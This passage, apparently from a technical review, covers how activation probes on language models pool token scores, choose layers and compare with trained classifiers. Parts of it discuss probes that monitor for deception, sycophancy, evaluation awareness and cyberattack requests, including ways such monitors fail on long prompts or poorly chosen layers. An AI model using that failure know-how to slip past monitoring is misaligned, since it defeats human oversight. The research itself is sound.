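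| Rule | Formula | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T)/T | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | largest s_t | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-k, here k = 2 | average of the k largest s_t | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Attention | Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = e^(q·h_t)/Σ_u e^(q·h_u) | 2.17 | 1.0 |

In the attention rule, q is a second weight vector, trained so that informative tokens count for more. In the table, q·h_t is set to 2 for the third token and 0 for the others, which gives the third token 71 percent of the weight. Text B scores higher under the last-token and mean rules, and text A scores higher under the other three.

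The mean suits questions about a whole text, such as whether a review is favourable overall, while the maximum suits questions about any part of it, such as whether a long conversation contains a threat. Using only the last token relies on the model having gathered the relevant information by the end. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last activation can reflect the entire text. But that activation is a compressed summary, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information that no single position retains. In Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues detected ambition better from the average activation than from the last token at most layers. The gap narrowed in deeper layers, as one would expect if the last token gathers information gradually.

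Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, because the dot product is linear. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) uses "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, and scoring that vector can give a different result from taking the largest token score. For example, if two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) and w = (1, −1), the largest token score is 2, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (2, 2), which scores 0.

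The sign of w also matters when the text score is the maximum. Reversing w turns the token scores of text A into −0.1, −0.2, −3.0 and −0.1, so the maximum changes from 3.0 to −0.1, rather than to −3.0. A mixed review can therefore have a high maximum for both positivity and negativity.

Before pooling, the researcher also has to decide which tokens to include. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on conversations that opened with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They scored only the reply, since a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the word "deceptive" in the instruction. For probes of whether a situation is high-stakes, they excluded the formatting markers around each message. These markers made up 53 percent of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes,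 so they diluted the average.

### Where a direction comes from and where it is applied

When pooling, the researcher chooses which token positions supply the activations used to compute w and, separately, which positions to apply w to. A direction can work well at the positions it came from and badly at others.

Sadeghi and Becker compared three ways of estimating a direction w and scoring texts with it, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In their main method, they estimated w from the last tokens of the training texts and scored new texts at the last token. For max pooling, they used the same w to score every token and took the largest score. For mean pooling, they averaged each text's activations, estimated a new w from these averages, and scored the averages of new texts. When pooling, they included only the answer for truthfulness but the whole review for sentiment.

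| Concept and model | AUROC, last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

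After correction for multiple comparisons, the last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The small gains from averaging on sentiment were not significant. Averaging may do less harm on sentiment because a review expresses it throughout, while the truth of an answer may depend on its last few words.

The larger losses under max pooling show that a direction estimated at the last token transfers poorly to earlier tokens, whose activations have different averages and spread. They don't show that the maximum is a bad rule in general. A fairer test of max pooling would have used a direction estimated from all the individual tokens, which Sadeghi and Becker did not do.

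Estimating a direction from averaged activations can unintentionally make text length matter. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs that consist of the same claim followed by "Yes" or "No". Activations before the final word are identical within a pair because they don't depend on later tokens. The difference between the two average activations is therefore the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. On 5,030 items, the averaged difference and the last-token difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.99999. Averaging adds no information here, but it gives a 10-token text five times as much influence on the difference in means as a 50-token text with an equally large last-token difference.

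Even neighbouring positions can give very different directions. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". All the prompts ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. The researchers extracted directions for 512 concepts from each position in Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether they could steer the model. For fears, directions from the opening marker had a success rate of 74.5 percent, while those from the other three positions had rates of 9 to 12 percent. For moods, directions from the closing marker had a success rate of 99.0 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the opening marker.

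Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. At each layer, they add up each of the four tokens' attention to the instruction and extract the direction from the token with the highest total on any prompt. This raised the average success rate of steering to 78.2 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for the best fixed position and 49.3 percent for the position used in earlier work. Most of the improvement came from directions for academic experts, and a fixed position did about as well for the other kinds of concept. Because they measured steering, their results only suggest that choosing tokens by attention would also improve a concept score.

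### Strong evidence in a few tokens

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found max pooling much more effective than Sadeghi and Becker did. They used texts and images in which people had marked the parts that express a concept, such as joy. Most tokens in the marked parts did not score clearly higher than tokens from texts or images without the concept. In one image collection, even at the best layer, only about 40 percent of the marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. Yet most images with a concept contained at least one of these high-scoring tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators.

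Their detector reports a concept if any token scores above a threshold, which is the same as applying the threshold to the maximum. They chose the threshold and layer on validation data and measured performance by F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the detector reports. The results for three text collections in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision were:

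| F1 | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (argumentative writing) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of the marked tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more of the tokens that express the concept, but also more unrelated ones.

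Goldberg and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose part of a model's attention block reads a concept direction and writes along it. Tokens with high scores then attend most to other tokens with high scores and add those tokens' content to their own activations. In a simplified model of this process, the gap between any two tokens' scores grows at each layer by a factor of 1 + λγV, where λ and γ measure how strongly the block writes and reads the concept, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the token scores. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the gaps among the highest grow fastest. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores shrink again. The theory does not explain why a few tokens start with much higher scores.

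These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether a concept occurs anywhere in a text, and one high-scoring token can be enough to show that it does. The truth of an answer depends on how its words combine, so a high score halfway through may reflect only the text up to that point.

Bajwa and Poesio found that the best rule can depend on the dataset, even for the same model. They trained probes on short artificial examples and tested them on different texts. For high-stakes situations, where the evidence may be anywhere in a conversation, probes that used every token had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.69 for last-token probes. For sycophancy, where a reply endorses a user's false claim, a last-token probe had the highest AUROC, 0.88, and the mean-pooled probes had the lowest. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template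 and usually differed only in the last word, so averaging diluted the difference. The last-token probes may partly have detected that the reply repeats the user's answer, which also happens when the user is right, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test for this.

### Learned attention weights

An attention probe learns which tokens to use, so in principle the researcher doesn't have to choose between the last token and the mean. It learns the vector q together with w. Some versions have several heads, each with its own q and w, and add up their scores. The research group EleutherAI also includes a learned position weight c, which changes the attention weights to

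a_t = e^(q·h_t + ct)/Σ_u e^(q·h_u + cu)

If q and c are zero, this is the mean. As c grows, all the weight moves to the last token. An attention probe can therefore reproduce either the mean or the last-token score, but training doesn't always produce the better one.

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models and two groups of datasets. On the first group, which included news topics, product reviews and short biographies, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes. Single-head attention probes had mixed results. On the second group, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and eight-head attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simple rule suits the dataset. The choice of optimiser also affected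 the comparison, since mean probes improved when EleutherAI trained them with a different optimiser from the one it used for the attention probes.

Other results also show small gains or none. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, an attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data but scored slightly below a probe that weights each token by that token's score on the test data. With few training examples, the mean probe was best, perhaps because it has fewer weights to learn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention probes did consistently worse than mean probes when the inputs were distances to reference activations, though the two were close on ordinary activations.

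Attention weights show which parts of a text a probe uses. On the biographies, for example, EleutherAI's probe attended to gendered words, which could alert a user that the probe relies on gender.

### The effect of text length

Adding up the token scores can make long texts score higher or lower just because they are long. If unrelated tokens average 0.1 because of a badly chosen zero point, a 10-token text scores 1 and a 1,000-token text scores 100. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this but dilutes evidence that appears in only a few tokens. Taking the maximum preserves that evidence, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

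Suppose the scores of unrelated tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares the average score of a text containing one relevant token, which scores 3, with the maximum score of a text containing none.

| Tokens | Expected mean, one relevant token | Expected maximum, no relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.51 |
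| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.24 |

At 1,000 tokens, the highest score in an unrelated text is typically above 3, so a threshold that works for short texts will cause many false alarms. The scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so the maximum grows more slowly with length, but it still grows. Top-k pooling with a fixed k has the same problem, while averaging a fixed percentage of the tokens dilutes evidence that appears in only a few of them.

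Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes and chose the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts containing whole code repositories, many close to a million tokens long.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
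|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 heads' maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over 10-token windows, attention within each | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean probe had missed only 13.7 percent of short attacks. Pooling within short windows worked best because a single odd token has less influence on a window's average, while a harmful sentence can still dominate it. Pooling explains only part of these differences, because every probe except the mean and the moving average first passed the activations through a small neural network. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its missed attacks to 1.3 percent, with false alarms at 1.2 percent, but took 22 times as much compute. A user who expects long texts should at least check the false alarm rate separately for each range of lengths.

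### Choosing a layer

The middle layers are a reasonable place to start. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in three models and found that, from three-eighths of the way through the layers onward, the AUROC for each concept and model varied by at most 0.04 across depths. The best layer still depends on the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio's selection procedure gave layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the best layer for detecting social bias was often the first or second, probably because particular words indicated the bias.

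A layer that works in one model may also be wrong for a larger one. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness was easiest to detect in late layers of the smaller Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, but in early layers of the larger ones.

Choosing a layer by its test result biases that result upwards, and the bias grows with the number of options the researcher tries. Suppose 32 layers are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 32 will then exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. Trying five pooling rules at every layer gives 160 combinations and raises the expected excess to about 0.05. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026)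 measured an average excess in accuracy of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average excess of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of the 36 cases it studied, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen that layer on the test data.

Using separate validation data removes this bias, but the chosen layer can still be poor if those data differ from the texts the score is meant for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to choose layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors. At those layers, both detectors were weak or close to chance on most of the evaluations.

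### Combining layers

A researcher can compute a score at each layer and combine them instead of choosing one layer. Activations often differ in size between layers, so the scores need a common scale. *Telling FIBS* (2026) divides the activations at each of six layers by their typical length in the training data. The simplest way to combine the scores is then to average them across layers.

A second classifier can also learn how much weight to give each layer. It needs layer scores for texts that the layer probes were not trained on, since overfitting would otherwise make an unreliable layer look reliable. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) obtains these scores by nested cross-validation, scoring each fifth of the training texts with probes trained on the other four fifths.

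Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared a combination of layers with the best single layer on four hallucination tasks. With linear regression at both stages in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was:

| Task | Best single layer | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

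The largest gain was on the general HaluEval task, where directions derived from question answering had to transfer to other kinds of response. Combining several layers may be safer than using one here, because the best layer for question answering may not be the best for other responses. The loss on HaluEval-Wild is weak evidence against combining layers, since each test set had only 50 queries and results varied widely between random splits.

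## Which method detects a concept most accurately

A trained probe should have an advantage when the test texts resemble the training texts, because it can still use any feature that separated the two sets in training. Two large comparisons gave different results for the size of that advantage. In one, which covered 500 concepts, subtracting averages did as well as training a probe. In the other, adjusting the same subtraction for within-class covariance raised the AUROC from 0.60–0.89 to 0.96–0.98. Neither comparison included a weighted token score, so the evidence about word lists is less direct.

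### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve ways of detecting a concept in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. A language model then writes a short description of what each direction, or feature, seems to respond to. *AxBench* sampled 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers, two in each model.

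For each concept, the positive examples were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and the negative examples were Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. Each method had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test texts also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Every token took the label of its text, and the difference in means and the probe were both computed from all the tokens. The paper describes the rule for combining token scores as the maximum in one place and the mean in another, so it is unclear which was used.

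| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| First principal component of the positive texts | 0.652 |

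The differences between the top three methods were not statistically significant. Difference in means and the probe tied when averaged over layers, but in the larger model difference in means was ahead by 0.022 in layer 20 and behind by 0.021 in layer 31. Each concept had about 36 positive and 36 negative test texts, so an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over 500 concepts makes the overall comparison precise, but the results are weak evidence about which method is better for any one concept.

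Word counts alone reached 0.914, so most of these concepts can be detected from a text's vocabulary. The training data also contain an unintended clue, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive texts and Gemma wrote all the negative ones. A direction could separate them partly by which model wrote them. Doing so would lower its score on the hard negatives, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

The methods differed more when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1 percent of the texts contained the concept. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of the negatives then gives about as many false alarms as there are positive texts. On balanced data, the difference in means, the probe and word counts all had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93. With rare concepts, the difference in means scored 0.71 to 0.79, the probe 0.68 to 0.73 and word counts 0.52 to 0.56. The difference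 in means outscored the probe in all four layers. These results are better evidence than the AUROCs for using the difference in means to monitor for rare concepts.

The autoencoders did poorly even though the concepts came from their own feature descriptions. Much of the problem lies in those descriptions, since using labelled texts to choose the feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

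*MAxBench* (2026) scores every feature by how well it separates labelled activations and then uses several of the best, because a single feature may not match the concept. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the penalty that keeps most features at zero also shrinks the remaining responses, which may reduce the contrast between the strongest tokens and moderate ones. So AxBench's lowest score for autoencoders partly reflects bad labels. But choosing a feature well requires labelled texts, and the difference in means did better with the same texts.

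### Truth and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well concepts are detected as λ increases, which moves the method from the Fisher discriminant toward the difference in means. They tested 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and added the plain difference in means as an endpoint. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

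The truthfulness test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Each text was a question followed by one of its true or false answers, which gave 5,882 texts in total. The directions were computed from half of the questions and tested on the other half. The sentiment test used the first 120 words of 2,000 Yelp reviews, with half held out for testing.

The best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.960 in LLaMA, 0.961 in Qwen and 0.968 in Gemma. For sentiment, the figures were 0.981, 0.966 and 0.978. In all six cases, the values of λ that gave an AUROC within one standard error of the best lay between 0.3τ and 3τ. The exact value matters little; for truthfulness in LLaMA, raising λ from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC by 0.0065.

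The plain difference in means did much worse, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.96 means the two averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.7 at 0.89 and only 0.4 at 0.60.

Gemma had the lowest AUROCs, 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Most of the length of its difference in means lies along directions that carry no information about the concept, and variation along those directions obscures the useful part of the score. Gemma's activations at this layer are also much larger, with a typical length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in LLaMA and 40 in Qwen. Size alone can't explain the result, though, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the unit of the scores. Adding the difference in means to Gemma's activations still changed the model's answers.

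Sadeghi and Becker limit their claim to directions computed by formula, because a logistic probe trained on fewer texts than coordinates can find a different direction. The advantage they report for covariance adjustment is too large for the choice of λ to explain. When they chose λ on half of the held-out texts and tested on the rest, the AUROCs stayed between 0.957 and 0.983.

### Why the two comparisons might disagree

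One possible explanation is the number of labelled texts, since estimating a covariance matrix takes far more of them than estimating an average. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,944 training answers and 1,000 training reviews, while AxBench used 144 texts per concept. AxBench trained its probe on every token of those texts, but tokens from the same text resemble one another, so they add less information than the same number of separate texts would.

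Regularisation may matter as much. Wu and colleagues' stated training objective for their probe does not penalise large weights, although they tuned each method's training settings. With a well-chosen penalty, a probe should rarely be less accurate than subtraction. Early stopping can have a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from zero weights on balanced classes, its first step points exactly along the difference in means. A briefly trained probe may match subtraction's accuracy because its direction is still close to that difference.

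The experiments also used activations from different tokens. AxBench used every token in each text, while Sadeghi and Becker used only the last. Averaging over a text cancels some of the variation between tokens, which may leave less for a covariance adjustment to remove.

How visible a concept is in the vocabulary does not seem to explain the difference in results. Covariance adjustment helped distinguish true from false answers to the same question, which can share nearly all their words. But it also helped detect sentiment in restaurant reviews, where the words reveal the concept, as they do for most of AxBench's concepts.

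Uneven activations explain part of the gap, especially in Gemma 3. The AxBench models are from the earlier Gemma 2 family, where the difference in means had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. Dividing each coordinate by its own variance might recover much of the loss in Gemma 3, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test this simpler correction. It may not be enough, because it ignores correlations between coordinates, and ignoring them weakened Bhandari and colleagues' probes.

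The test texts also differ. Sadeghi and Becker take their training and test texts from the same collections, which suits a method that uses every reliable difference. AxBench has hard negatives only in its test set, so a probe that relied on the writer or on a telltale word would score worse there. AxBench is therefore partly a test of distribution shift, and its tie is weak evidence about performance on texts just like the training set. Running the full range of λ on AxBench's texts, with and without the hard negatives, would show how much each explanation contributes.

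### Probes against yes/no answers

A researcher could also ask the model directly instead of using a direction. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares this approach with probes, using sentences from company reports and news articles. Expert annotators had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance. The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B.

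To score the model's own answer, the researchers asked whether a sentence concerned the topic. They added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", with and without a leading space, did the same for "no", and computed

score = P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no))

If the "yes" variants have a total probability of 0.3 and the "no" variants 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This score ranks sentences in the same order as the log ratio of the summed probabilities, so it is a word-based score with "yes" and "no" as its two poles. It needs no labelled texts.

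The study's main results compare methods tested on different numbers of sentences. The probes were tested on all 2,000 sentences through five-fold cross-validation, with each probe trained on 1,600, while the yes/no scores were tested on only 500. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with probes trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on the same 500. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models, along with results for probes trained on fewer sentences.

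| Topic | Yes/no answer | Probe, 100 labels | Probe, 250 labels | Probe, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 90.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| Social | 81.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Governance | 80.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 86.8% |

With 1,000 labels, the probe beat the model's answer in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Nine of the differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe matched or beat the model's answer in eight combinations with 100 labels and in eleven with 250.

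The small label counts somewhat understate the data used to develop the probes. The researchers had already used 500 validation sentences to choose how each probe pooled its tokens, and had tried several prompts for the probes. They did not choose the yes/no prompt based on how well the yes/no answers performed.

Accuracy also makes the model's answers look worse than they are, because it depends on the cut-off. On environmental sentences in Llama, the probe was 7.4 points more accurate, but its AUROC was only 0.014 higher. The model ranked the sentences well, but accepting "yes" whenever it was more likely than "no" put the cut-off in the wrong place. Adjusting the cut-off with a small labelled set could correct this without a probe. Averaged over the models, the probe's AUROC was higher by about 0.07 for social sentences and 0.06 for governance, but only about 0.01 for environmental ones.

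### Recursive Feature Machines

The same study tested Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which find concept directions with a nonlinear classifier. An RFM first fits a kernel regression, which predicts a label for an activation from its distances to the training activations. At each training activation x_i, it then computes the gradient g_i, the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. From these it builds the matrix

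M = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

The next round of regression measures the squared distance between two activations x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), so differences along influential directions count for more. After several rounds, the top eigenvectors of M, the directions along which the predictions change most, serve as concept directions.

Suppose two gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their average is zero, but M has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is the first axis. An RFM can therefore find an axis even if the concept is present at both ends and absent in the middle. A projection onto that axis can't represent this pattern, so keeping only the direction discards part of what the classifier learned.

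Beaglehole and colleagues reported strong results for RFMs on hallucination tasks, but the gains over linear classifiers were often small. At the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was:

| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

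The RFM was slightly worse on the standard HaluEval task. Its clearest gain was on the general task. The differences on HaluEval-Wild were smaller than the variation between random splits.

On the company sentences, the probe beat the top RFM direction in all twelve combinations, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, with the same 1,000 training and 500 test sentences. Only five of the accuracy differences and eight of the AUROC differences were significant after correction. The RFM's average accuracy was 91.5 percent for environmental sentences, 84.8 percent for social and 82.1 percent for governance. A probe trained on 100 sentences was about as accurate as the RFM for environmental and governance sentences, and more accurate for social ones.

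The two methods in this comparison differed in more than their directions. The probe had a second classifier that learned how much weight to give each layer, whereas the RFM score averaged all layers equally, including any that carried little information. The methods also used different prompts in ten of the twelve combinations. When both used the same prompt on governance sentences, the probe was more accurate than the top RFM direction in 20 of 21 cases, which covered seven prompts and three models.

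Changing the prompt changed the RFM's accuracy by 8 to 9 points and a last-token probe's by 3 to 5 points. The RFM's change was larger than the average gap between the two methods. Both methods did worst, or nearly worst, when the prompt was just the sentence, with no question or definition.

### Text-only and fine-tuned classifiers

A probe's accuracy means more when it beats methods that don't use the model's activations. The researchers trained logistic regression on vectors from a separate text-embedding model and on TF-IDF features, which count words and word pairs and give more weight to rare ones. They also quote published results for RoBERTa classifiers, small language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for these topics.

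| Accuracy | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Text embeddings | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| TF-IDF | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The first three rows come from cross-validation over the same 2,000 sentences. The top row is the best result from several models and pooling rules, selected on those same sentences, so it slightly overstates the probe's accuracy. Even so, the probe has no clear advantage over the text embeddings. The embeddings were less accurate on governance, but their AUROC of 0.918 was slightly higher than the probes', which again suggests that their cut-off was badly placed.

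Word counts came within a percentage point of the probe on governance. The annotators agreed least on this topic, where all three gave the same label to 87 percent of sentences, so some apparent errors may be disputes about the label. The fine-tuned classifiers were the most accurate on every topic, though by only 0.6 percentage points on environmental sentences.

Counting how many words from a short list appear in each sentence worked badly. With 16 terms per topic, the AUROCs were 0.88, 0.73 and 0.77. These results don't reliably predict how a weighted token score would do with the same terms, since the uncertainty words in U-Space worked far better when applied to activations than when counted.

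### Counting the relevant sentences in a paragraph

The company data have only yes-or-no labels, so the researchers also built paragraphs with a known amount of each topic. They joined 5 or 10 sentences, k of which were relevant, and scored the whole paragraph with methods trained on single sentences. They made 30 ten-sentence paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10. They measured Spearman's correlation between the score and k.

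The correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean-pooled probes, depending on the model and topic. It was 0.61 to 0.89 for probes using the pooling rule that had been most accurate on validation sentences, and 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of five RFM directions. Mean pooling has an advantage here because an average over tokens rises with the share of the paragraph that is relevant.

A score that classifies single sentences accurately can still be a poor measure of k, the number of relevant sentences in a paragraph. For environmental sentences in Gemma, the five-direction RFM score had an AUROC of 0.983, but its correlation with k was only 0.41. The correlation fell to 0.15 after excluding paragraphs in which all or none of the sentences were relevant. A researcher who wants to know how much of a report concerns the environment could therefore choose the wrong score by relying on AUROC alone.

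### Two words against thousands of labelled pairs

A very simple direction can work well, as a comparison on the Utility dataset shows. The dataset contains pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting to wear a protective mask to a pet store counts as more pleasant than forgetting to wear one to a nursing home. Researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat to consider the amount of happiness in each scenario, standardised the activations, and checked whether each direction gave the more pleasant scenario the higher score.

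Logistic regression trained on almost 7,000 pairs had an accuracy of about 83 percent. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" in the same prompt gave a direction with an accuracy of about 78 percent. Random directions reached around 60 percent in later layers, after the researchers had oriented them towards the pleasant end. The logistic regression weights had low cosine similarity with every other direction, so methods with similar accuracy had found different axes.

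The two-word direction resembles a weighted token score in that the researcher supplies only words. But it is a difference in means with one text on each side, because it comes from activations rather than the unembedding matrix. Standardising the activations may also have helped by stopping a few large coordinates from dominating.

### What a fair three-way test would need

Donnelly and colleagues tried all three kinds of score on evaluation awareness, but none consistently beat chance, so we can't use their result to rank the methods. A useful test would start with concepts that at least one method can detect, including some that are easy to name, such as anger, and some with no obvious words, such as the truth of a statement. It should also include word counts and yes/no answers as baselines, since a direction that can't beat them has little practical value for detection.

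Every method should use the same texts, preferably written by people, with the same mix of writers in both classes. Researchers should choose the layer and pooling rule for every method on the same validation texts, and compute each direction from the kinds of token it will score. They must fix the word list before seeing the results, and read it through both the logit lens and the J-lens. They should also include plain, standardised and covariance-adjusted versions of the difference in means. Otherwise, a loss like the one in Gemma 3 could be mistaken for a weakness of subtraction when the cause is scale.

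A comparison of methods should vary the number of labels, starting from zero. A word list and a yes/no question both work without labels, and many users need to know how many labels it takes for a probe to become more accurate than either. Testing only a probe trained on 1,000 texts doesn't show this. The count should include the labels used to choose the layer, the prompt and the penalty.

The test also has to be large enough to detect small differences. At an AUROC of 0.95, even 250 positive and 250 negative texts give a standard error of about 0.01 for each method, which is half the gap between subtraction and the probe in some AxBench layers. Comparing the methods text by text usually reduces the error in their difference, because a text that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the others.

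## Whether the score measures how much of a concept is present

Most concept directions come from texts labeled as one of two classes, such as positive or negative. These labels don't show which texts within a class express the concept more strongly. Using the score to measure degree therefore requires further evidence, and how much depends on what the score will be used for.

### Order, distance and probability

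The weakest useful claim about a concept score is that it ranks texts correctly, so a higher score means more of the property. A stronger claim is that its intervals are equal, so going from 1 to 2 is as big a change as going from 2 to 3. Calling one text "twice as positive" as another also requires a score of zero to mean none of the property, but the zero of a concept score is usually a convention. A calibrated probability that a text is positive doesn't measure how positive it is, because a mildly but unmistakably positive review should get nearly the same probability as a rave.

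AUROC on two classes tests none of these claims. Suppose people rate eight reviews from 1 to 9, and we call the lower four negative and the upper four positive:

| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every positive review scores above every negative one, so the AUROC is 1. The Spearman correlation between rating and score is 0.76 across all eight reviews, but exactly 0 within each class. If many texts were split evenly into two halves, with a random order inside each half, the overall correlation would average 0.75. A fairly high correlation with graded ratings can therefore come entirely from separating the top half from the bottom half. Computing the correlation within each half would show whether this is the case.

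Equal intervals matter when scores are averaged. Suppose scores of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to human ratings of 5, 6 and 9, so the ranking is right but the steps are unequal. One critic's two reviews score 0 and 2, and another's both score 1. Both critics' scores average 1, but their ratings average 7 and 6.

Spearman's correlation ignores this kind of stretching. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is affected by stretching but also by how the items are spread out. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared the main axis of emotion activations in a Gemma model with human ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are. The Pearson correlation was 0.72, lower than Sofroniew and colleagues had found in Claude. This may be partly because some of the emotions in Claude form a separate cluster, which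 raises the correlation without making the order of the emotions more accurate.

### Human ratings of sentiment

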